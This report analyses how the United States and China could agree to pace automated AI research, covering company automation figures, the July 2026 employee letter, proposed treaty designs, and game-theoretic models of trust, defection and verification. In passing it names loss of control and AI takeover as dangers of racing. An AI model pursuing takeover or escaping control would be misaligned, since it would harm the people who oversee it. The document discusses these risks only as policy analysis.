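# Trust and Defection in International Agreements to Pace Automated AI Research

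## What an agreement to pace automated AI research would limit

In automated AI research and development (R&D), AI systems do a large share of the work that human researchers and engineers used to do. The systems write code, run experiments, read the results and report to a person, who may supervise them closely or loosely. Pacing this work means limiting its speed through a cap, a pause, or a slowdown that begins under agreed conditions. AI companies, their employees and policy institutes are discussing how the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, could agree to do this.

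Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Defection means breaking an agreement's limits while the other party keeps to them, and a secret advance is defection through hidden progress in AI capability. Verification is the process by which a party gains justified confidence that the other is complying. Monitoring is the part of verification that collects evidence, from sources such as inspections, chip records and intelligence. Even extensive monitoring verifies little if the evidence fits both compliance and cheating.

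### How far automation has gone

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most detailed figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. It rates its own work on a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

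Anthropic assigned these grades to its own work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company built the index, which it calls a prototype, from internal records, such as Slack messages, that outsiders cannot read. The steep rise also depends on where one draws the line between close direction and supervision, which is partly a matter of judgement.

OpenAI describes a similar shift with different measures, also self-reported. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour (an agent is an AI system that works through a task step by step on its own). Jungco (2026) pointed out in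 *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure counts the hours that agents run, not the output of 3.1 additional researchers. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

OpenAI also used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' output by phase of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the findings. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share. A human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

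A partial outside check followed on 5 November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the estimate. METR agreed with the companies on the extent of automation. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

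Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point of this trend recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy think tank, cites a simple METR forecast in which AI performs over 99 per cent of AI R&D tasks by 2032. Automated AI research is already under way and has no obvious starting point, so negotiators would have to choose the level of automation at which limits begin.

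### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They argue that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* interprets the letter as calling for neither a stop nor a pause.

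In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted an unofficial copy of the launch-day list, which has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August, the programmer Simon Willison cited 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. thezvi reproduces a tally from the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. So the letter has strong support among senior researchers, but the views of most staff are unknown.

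Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the letter does not commit any company to slow anything.

The text does not define pacing, and Fortune (2026) called its language "slightly vague". It does not specify which activities would be limited, what would trigger a limit, or how long a limit would last. IFP lists other questions a policy would have to settle, including where the freed chips and researchers should go and how long governments have to decide.

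Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of recent hacking incidents, while signatories had in mind machines that displace humanity. The blogger thezvi agreed that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but defended it because a blunter text would have lost signatures. Comments from signatories show that people who disagree about a pause signed the same text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. A colleague who goes by viemccoy also signed but promised to fight any permanent pause.

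### What existing designs would limit, and for how long

IFP's own proposal is the mildest of the more specific designs. Officials would specify which automated R&D activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. No limit would apply until a developer crossed a threshold. Incentives would then draw chips and staff away from the risky activity and toward uses such as serving existing models to more customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis and gives no end date, but it expects the safety research to let automated AI research continue. Even with pacing, the frontier might move much faster than it does today. IFP wants to avoid leaps like that of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with a marked jump in hacking ability, arriving every week or every day.

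An episode at OpenAI gives some idea of how such a shift works. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the share of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. This evidence covers only one week at one company, and the restriction was a security measure with no incentive attached. Still, it suggests that limiting a named activity can leave total research effort almost unchanged unless the agreement also governs where the resources go.

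Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, is a pause that the United States and China would verify. It differs from IFP's design in what counts as a violation. IFP's rule lets a developer automate as much as it likes below the threshold, so the parties must agree on how to measure automation before they can agree that anyone has cheated. Under a pause, continuing the prohibited kind of research is a violation. The parties still have to define that kind of research, and they need a rule for ending the pause, or one side may consider it finished before the other does.

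The strictest terms are those of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from MIRI. It would take effect with no trigger and last until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. A coalition under the United States and China would limit the compute that goes into training a model, which the draft counts in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations of a training run:

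| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The upper threshold is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about four times the permitted maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure, which the coalition could revise, because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

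A limit on chips would help enforce the limit on training. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a common training format, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, 16 of them would perform 8 × 10^15 operations per second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a training run that requires approval without getting it, but a prohibited run would take years or many more chips.

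Compute thresholds become less effective over time because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. These restrictions matter more for automated AI R&D than they may have seemed to in 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt progress before any AI could automate AI research, and Anthropic's figures suggest that AI can already automate some of it. The draft permits inference, the running of existing models, which is also how an AI agent would search for a better training algorithm. Only the research restrictions would stop that search, though the training thresholds would stop the agent from testing what it found at full scale.

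Slowing this research has drawbacks, and critics doubt that the danger justifies them. IFP, though it favours preparation, warns that slower progress at the frontier could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, in which case a limit would slow some safety work too. The danger is also uncertain, since full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI and give up the American lead, but reply that no other field would tolerate even a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Uncertainty about the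 risk is a stronger objection to an open-ended halt, which forgoes benefits from the first day whether or not the danger is real, than to IFP's conditional limit, which forgoes little before a threshold is crossed. However, the conditional limit protects no one if the threshold is in the wrong place.

### An activity, not a stock of weapons

Inspectors can check a limit on missiles by counting them, but automated AI R&D has nothing comparable to count. It is a process that takes place on servers and in conversations among research staff. Its products are code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), all of which can be copied in moments.

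Of the things an agreement could limit, chips are the easiest to count. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. But a chip count measures what a country could do without showing what it is doing, because the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and run a research agent in the afternoon.

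The purpose of research is even harder to observe. IFP's design encourages safety research, which uses the same chips, agents and people as the work the design would discourage. Anthropic classified about 6 per cent of its AI R&D compute as safety research during a sample week in July 2026. A rival government would have to trust that classification or find a way to test it. Many experiments are hard to classify anyway, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

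Developers themselves have trouble measuring automated AI research. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and notes that the amount of code its teams produce is easy to collect but hard to interpret. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and access to its internal data and staff, yet researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what much of the evidence meant. A foreign inspector would have less access and more reason for suspicion. Inspecting data centres would also miss some relevant facts, because people still choose what the agents work on and can do so from an office. Scher and colleagues would therefore supplement chip tracking with researcher interviews and whistleblower reports.

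## What each side gains by complying or defecting

Suppose two countries have agreed to pause research that makes AI more capable. Each government then decides, without seeing what the other does, whether to comply or to carry on in secret. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this situation with four payoffs for each party. C is a party's payoff when both comply, T when it alone defects, R when both race, and S when it alone complies. (Many textbooks use R for mutual cooperation instead.)

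| | The other complies | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | C | S |
| Defect | T | R |

The order of these four numbers determines whether a party has a reason to defect. People who disagree about whether a pacing agreement could work often disagree about that order without saying so.

### Building the payoffs

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models each country's payoff using Y, the value it places on survival apart from any power over its rival, and Z, the additional value of the strategic control that a lead in advanced AI would bring. A country that advances alone gets all of Z. If both comply or both advance, each gets only a share, χ. Developing AI subtracts c from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts a smaller amount, d. A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, wipes out both Y and Z. Its probability is p₀ when neither country advances, p₁ when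 one does and p₂ when both do.

- C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d
- T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
- R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

Each formula multiplies what a country would have if it survived by its chance of surviving, then subtracts what it spent. In his example, Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and χ at one half, with costs of 0.8 for developing and 0.2 for pausing. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries comply, 20 per cent if only one advances and 40 per cent in a race.

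- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If the other country complies, a country gets 3.2 by defecting and 2.5 by complying. If the other country defects, it gets 1.0 by defecting and 0.6 by complying. This is a prisoner's dilemma: defecting is better either way, so both countries defect and get 1.0 each when they could have had 2.5. A country that defects alone doubles the risk of catastrophe and spends 0.6 more than by pausing, but it takes all of the control instead of half, and with these payoffs the extra control is worth more than the extra risk and spending.

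Promises would not secure compliance in Gan's game, because even a government certain that its rival would keep its word would gain 0.7 in payoff by defecting. Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing defection, but this game is played only once.

The example cannot show that the real contest is a prisoner's dilemma, because Gan assumes that order of payoffs and picks numbers that fit it. He also says that no evidence guides the values of Y and Z. The formulas are more useful for finding out which beliefs produce which game. The variations below are this report's own calculations with Gan's formulas, and they use his value for every input unless the text says otherwise.

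### If advancing alone is as dangerous as a race

Gan assumes that one country advancing is half as dangerous as two. This is partly reasonable, because two programmes mean two chances of failure and a country with no competitor has less reason to cut corners. But a country that advances in secret may rush because it fears discovery, and one uncontrolled system could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

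Suppose that a lone racer creates the same 40 per cent risk as two racers. T falls from 3.2 to 2.2 and S from 0.6 to 0.4, while C and R stay at 2.5 and 1.0. A country now does better by complying if its rival complies, but still does better by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt (also an assurance game or trust dilemma), after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Mutual compliance and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither country gains by switching on its own.

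Which one a country should choose depends on how likely it thinks the other is to comply. Call that probability q. Complying pays at least as much as defecting when

2.5q + 0.4(1 − q) ≥ 2.2q + 1.0(1 − q),

which means that q must be at least two-thirds. Complying gains 0.3 if the other country complies and loses 0.6 if it defects. With twice as much to lose as to gain, a country needs the good outcome to be twice as likely as the bad one.

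The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the lone racer's risk passes 34 per cent, the point at which T equals C. This changes little in practice at first, because just above 34 per cent a country would need to be almost certain of the other's compliance to prefer complying itself. At 37 per cent, it would still need to be about 79 per cent sure. The required confidence also depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If domination by the rival were bad enough to lower S from 0.4 to −0.8, with the other payoffs unchanged, the required confidence would rise from two-thirds to about 86 per cent.

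The danger deters cheating only if it falls on a country that advances alone. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. If that danger arises only when both countries race, it lowers the payoff from both racing (R) but not the payoff from advancing alone (T), so a country whose rival complies is as tempted to cheat as before. If the risk of a two-sided race exceeds about 53 per cent, R falls below the payoff from holding back while the rival advances (S), and a country would rather hold back than respond to its rival's advance. Gan finds the same problem when he uses the 80 per cent race risk from the scenario behind his model. The leader would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme, and a rival that knows this has less reason to fear a response if it cheats.

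### If a party would rather race

A more confident government might put the risk from a race at 15 per cent and expect to end up with 80 per cent of the control. It would then value a race at 0.85 × 4.2 − 0.8, or 2.77. If it expects only half of the control under an agreement, compliance by both sides is still worth 2.5, so it prefers the race.

Verification cannot help with this party. Even perfect proof that the other country is complying would guarantee it a payoff of only 2.5, less than it expects from racing, so it would have no reason to sign. If it did sign, it would have an even stronger reason to cheat, because advancing alone at 15 per cent risk would give it 3.45.

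| Inputs | C | T | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Lone racer's risk raised to 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Stag hunt |
| Race and lone-racer risk 15%; 80% of control from a race | 2.5 | 3.45 | 2.77 | 0.65 | Preference for racing |

Neither belief produces this result alone. A race is worth 1.75 with a 15 per cent risk and evenly split control, and 1.72 with 80 per cent of the control and Gan's original 40 per cent risk. Even with no risk, an evenly split race would be worth only 2.2, because the country would still bear the cost of developing AI. So a party that prefers racing must expect to win, and two rivals can both expect this even though they cannot both be right.

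Better terms might persuade a confident leader to sign an agreement even if better inspections would not, but they can also make the follower harder to trust. Gan gives a country the same share of control under an agreement as in a race, reasoning that a pause freezes the gap between countries. A leader that kept its 80 per cent share under the agreement would value compliance at 3.58, well above the value of racing. The follower would keep only 20 per cent. At Gan's original risks, it would get 1.42 from complying and 3.2 from cheating successfully, so its temptation to cheat would be 1.78, compared with 0.7 under an even split.

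### Which game the United States and China are in

The choice between complying and defecting is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios applied the term to both laboratories and countries when it reported on the open letter of July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller argument in 2024, which the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. He wrote that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that being months behind could mean being behind for good, and that the temptation to break out of a treaty would be too great.

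The same post quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks nuclear deterrence is a poor guide. A country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve, using them only if its enemy attacks. But those who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) believe that building it and using it are the same act. A country that discovers its rival's system too late has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

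The post answers with a simple calculation. Let the payoff be zero if nobody builds superintelligence, and let a catastrophe be D times as bad as winning is good. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + D). This threshold is 50 per cent, Ash's figure, if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't change the threshold, but it does affect how sure a country must be of the other's compliance, as the arithmetic on S showed.

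Ash's 50 per cent is therefore a judgement about values as much as about risk. A commenter on the post thought the author might have the values wrong, because superintelligence could let a leader personally live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, which might make winning worth far more than a philosopher assumes. The author replied that government decision-makers don't think that way, although the heads of AI companies might.

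Gan's example needs a much higher risk than 10 per cent because it values control four times as much as survival. If the lone racer's risk stayed at 20 per cent, a government that valued survival at 8 instead of 1 would get 8.8 from either complying or cheating. Any higher value for survival would make complying the better reply to a rival that complies, so two governments could agree on every probability and still have different incentives.

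In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive the trust dilemma from an assumption made by advocates of racing, that the first country with superintelligence will gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival would see an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the system was finished. They also argue that losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be disastrous, and that the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their own country, including its democratic institutions.

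In their illustrative table, a country gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. These values come from reading the column player's payoff first, as their definition of a trust dilemma requires. By the same kind of arithmetic as before, a country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This threshold is far lower than two-thirds only because mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone.

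Katzke and Futerman go too quickly from "both countries would prefer not to race" to "neither would race if the other held back". The first claim is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. The second is true only if advancing alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the "non-negligible" probability of disaster they mention would not be enough to make it worse under Gan's values. A secret advance also provokes no attack until someone discovers it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project of this size would be hard to hide, given its energy use, supply chains and staff. To the extent that they are right, the lone racer risks war, which strengthens their case. Automated research that runs on chips already installed for other purposes might be easier to conceal.

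They also describe a case in which a state races although it fears the result. In this case, the United States is 90 per cent confident that it can control superintelligence, which leaves a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it races. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 per cent. Convincing evidence about China's plans could therefore change its decision without changing its view of the technology.

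The game can be a prisoner's dilemma even when a lone racer is as dangerous as two. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Acceleration by either imposes the same catastrophe cost on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from a better chance of finishing first exceeds that cost, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if it does not. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 per cent. The country would accelerate if the catastrophe cost were less than 30 per cent of the difference in payoff between finishing first and second. Similarly, in Gan's formulas, with the lone racer's risk at 40 per cent, cheating becomes the better choice again once control is worth more than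 6. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, calculate how costly a loss of control would have to be. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. A country that pauses may still win later, but more safely. Take two equally capable countries in a contest where the winner takes everything and both know fairly well what building superintelligence would require. Putting those values into their formulas gives these results:

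| Cost of losing control, relative to the benefit of a safe win | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses only if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause whatever the other does |

If winning brings only 70 per cent of the maximum advantage, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The middle range is wide in both cases, which supports the view that trust is the main obstacle. Roussel and colleagues also find a situation in which a country with a large lead pauses while the follower races, because the leader's advantage lets it be careful and the follower sees a chance to overtake. Their 15 per cent estimate is based on surveys in which AI researchers gave the odds of very bad outcomes. It does not measure how much a race would add to the danger, and a government that believed the figure was lower would have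 to fear a larger loss before it paused.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that those who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field, see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They represent this view with payoffs to each side of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. They think the view underestimates the dangers of racing, including preventive war, a gradual transfer of power to AI systems and outright AI takeover, and they doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers.

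This doubt about the prize could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or even make complying the better choice whatever the other country does. If control were worth 1.5 instead of 4 in Gan's example, C would be about 1.4, T 1.2, R 0.25 and S 0.6, and neither country would need an agreement to hold back. But persuading one government that the prize is small would not be enough, because a rival that still expected winning to bring domination would still have a reason to advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence its opponent's choice.

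Many American officials and investors say that the United States must win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, and a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They also quote the venture capital firm a16z, which named Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest single risk. We can't tell from such statements alone whether the speaker would reject a treaty that worked or is in a prisoner's dilemma and expects every treaty to fail, because both would lead someone to demand victory. Aschenbrenner expects failure, since he objects that an agreement would not last. The a16z position is closer to a preference for racing. Under Gan's formulas, that position requires either low risk and confidence of winning, or a belief that an agreement would end the United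 States' lead.

These judgements can change. In 2024 Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman), but in 2026 he signed the letter on pacing. Roussel and colleagues think governments are increasingly worried about losing control, citing the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments founded afterwards. But the AI Action Plan came after both, and President Trump has since dismissed such fears. Concern is better documented among researchers than among the people who would decide whether to comply.

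Less is known about how Chinese leaders see the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries symmetrically, and Gan uses the same values for both in his main example. This simplifies the mathematics, but it assumes that China values the outcomes as the United States does, which is what an American negotiator would most want to find out. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but says it is unclear how much weight the remark deserves. Roussel and colleagues report that opponents of a moratorium cite the roadmap towards superintelligence that Alibaba's chief executive announced, with more than $53 billion in investment, but a company's plans are weak evidence of what its government would do under a treaty.

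### What trust means in each game

In a stag hunt, trust is a belief about what the other country will do. Each country wants to comply if the other does, but fears being the only one to do so. In the example above, raising a country's confidence that the other will comply from 60 to 70 per cent would be enough to change its choice. Evidence that the other side has stopped can change that choice even without a threat of punishment. The country must also believe that its rival's payoffs are those of a stag hunt. If they are those of a prisoner's dilemma, the rival will cheat whatever it has promised, and complying in the hope of reassuring it would be a mistake.

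In a prisoner's dilemma, trusting the other country to comply does not remove the incentive to cheat, because cheating on a compliant country yields a payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.5 for complying. Each side needs a reason to expect that defecting will leave it worse off. Inspections could provide one if they uncovered a secret advance early enough for the other country to restart its own programme. The cheating country would then receive the race payoff of 1.0, less than the 2.5 it gave up. Inspections can deter cheating even if they are not certain to discover it, as Gan's analysis of monitoring shows, but the other country must be able to respond in time and must prefer responding to waiting.

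An outside observer may be unable to tell why a government keeps racing. The government could fear being cheated, intend to cheat, or expect to win, and in every case it has reason to say publicly that it fears being cheated. Negotiators who do not know its motive would be safer designing for the prisoner's dilemma, since inspections strict enough to make cheating unprofitable would also reassure a country that was willing to hold back if others did.

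## How this differs from ordinary cooperation problems

Countries keep many agreements without inspectors. If one government breaks a trade deal by taxing imported steel, its partner can tax that country's grain the following year. Both expect to go on trading, so breaking the deal gains little. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained this kind of cooperation in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move. It won again in a second, larger tournament, whose entrants knew the first one's results.

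### Punishment that comes later

Suppose two countries repeatedly play the game from the previous section, with Gan's payoffs of 2.5 for mutual compliance (C), 3.2 for cheating alone (T) and 1.0 for a race (R). Each complies until the other cheats, then races in every round after that. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. δ is low if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

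- Complying throughout is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, or C/(1 − δ).
- Cheating now is worth T once and R ever after, or T + δR/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that complying is at least as good when

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, which means δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

So for complying to be worth more than cheating, a government has to care only about a third as much about the next round as about this one. At a weight of 0.5, complying is worth 5.0 and cheating 4.2, but at 0.2, complying is worth 3.1 and cheating 3.45. The threat to race in response to cheating is also believable, because a country whose rival cheats gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to comply alone (S).

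Countries must be slightly more patient for a more forgiving punishment to deter cheating. Against tit for tat, a country could alternate between cheating and complying, with payoffs of 3.2 and 0.6. This stops being better than steady compliance once δ reaches (T − C)/(C − S), or about 0.37.

Cooperation can also survive when discovery is slow or unlikely. If nobody notices the cheating for four rounds, the required weight rises to 0.75 per round, which two governments that expect a long relationship can still meet. When δ is 0.9, even a 5 per cent chance of discovery in each round roughly cancels the gain from cheating, because the cheat will probably be caught eventually and still has many rounds of cooperation to lose.

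### When one secret advance settles the contest

All of this depends on there being a later round. Gan's model removes it: once a secret advance has gone unanswered for too long, it is final, and the other country has no further move with which to punish it. Its only chance to respond comes earlier. Let p be the probability that it discovers the advance and restarts its own programme in time. The cheat then gets R with probability p and T otherwise, so complying is at least as good when

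C ≥ (1 − p)T + pR, which means p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) ≈ 0.32.

The ratio is the same as before because in both cases a cheat receives some mixture of T and R, and cheating stops being worthwhile when R has a weight of at least 0.32. In a repeated relationship, that weight comes from future rounds, which arrive whether or not anyone has inspected anything. When an undetected advance wins permanently, that weight can come only from detecting the cheating in time. A patient government is then as tempted to cheat as an impatient one, and even conclusive proof does not deter cheating if it arrives a month too late.

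The figure of 32 per cent depends on Gan's payoffs, which are uncertain. If a government valued strategic control at 20 instead of 4, the required probability would be about 62 per cent. As that value rose without limit, the probability would approach but never exceed 70 per cent. The compliant country is also exposed if the probability is only the minimum 32 per cent, because a rival that cheated anyway, through misjudgement or recklessness, would succeed about two times in three.

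Some features of the AI case make cooperation easier. Gan cites Axelrod and Robert Keohane's argument that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and there are few players. A pause between two leading powers would meet both conditions.

### Research gains that may compound

Unlike an extra missile, an AI system that improves AI research might help its owner build the next one, and a small head start could then grow by itself.

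Gan's model shows how quickly this could happen if the effect is strong. It covers AI progress from the automation of machine-learning engineering to the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Covering this distance takes 18 months at full speed, and the first half takes 15 of them. A developer six months ahead of an identical rival leads by about a tenth of the total distance in month 6 and about seven-tenths in month 18. The lead is still six months, but developers make far more progress per month by then. The inputs come from a scenario, so they illustrate compounding but are not evidence for it.

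Compounding also makes cheating harder to undo. A country caught in time would keep the methods it had discovered and the better AI researchers it had built, so its payoff could stay above the race payoff of 1.0 assumed in the calculation above. If its payoff were 2.0, the probability of timely detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 32 to 58 per cent. If it were more than 2.5, the country would gain from cheating even if timely detection were certain.

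### Permitted and forbidden work that look alike

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when states can protect themselves without frightening one another. His answer depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. A government that builds only fortifications can make itself safer and show that it has no plan to invade. If the same weapons serve for both attack and defence, a peaceful government looks like an aggressive one. The situation is most dangerous when attack also has the advantage, because neither side can safely wait to see what the other does.

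If a head start in AI is decisive, automated AI R&D resembles this most dangerous case. Because safety and capability research share the same resources, a government that means to comply cannot prove it by choosing peaceful projects. The overlap also weakens the evidence a rival collects. Suppose the rival puts the chance of cheating at 10 per cent, and a pattern of chip use appears in 60 per cent of months when a country cheats and 40 per cent when it complies. Seeing that pattern should raise the rival's estimate only to about 14 per cent. Few governments would restart a dangerous programme on that basis, so "detection" in the formula has to mean a finding strong enough to act on.

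Negotiators can make the distinction clearer by using a cruder rule. A ban on all large training runs is easier to check than a ban on research intended to increase capability, but it also stops safety research that needs large runs.

### Promises that a shift in power undoes

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that each would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach one. A deal that both sides want can fail because one of them will later have reason to break it. A country that is growing stronger cannot easily convince its rival that it will show restraint once it is strong, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still can.

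The same difficulty blocks an arrangement that would otherwise suit two AI powers. Suppose one country develops advanced AI alone, at the 20 per cent risk that Gan assigns to a single developer, and promises half of the resulting control to the other. By Gan's formulas, the developer gets 1.6 and the country that waits gets 2.2, while each would get 1.0 from racing. But once the system works, the developer has no material reason to keep its promise, because keeping all the control gives it 3.2 and leaves the other country with 0.6. The waiting country should agree only if it sees at least a 25 per cent chance that the developer will keep its word.

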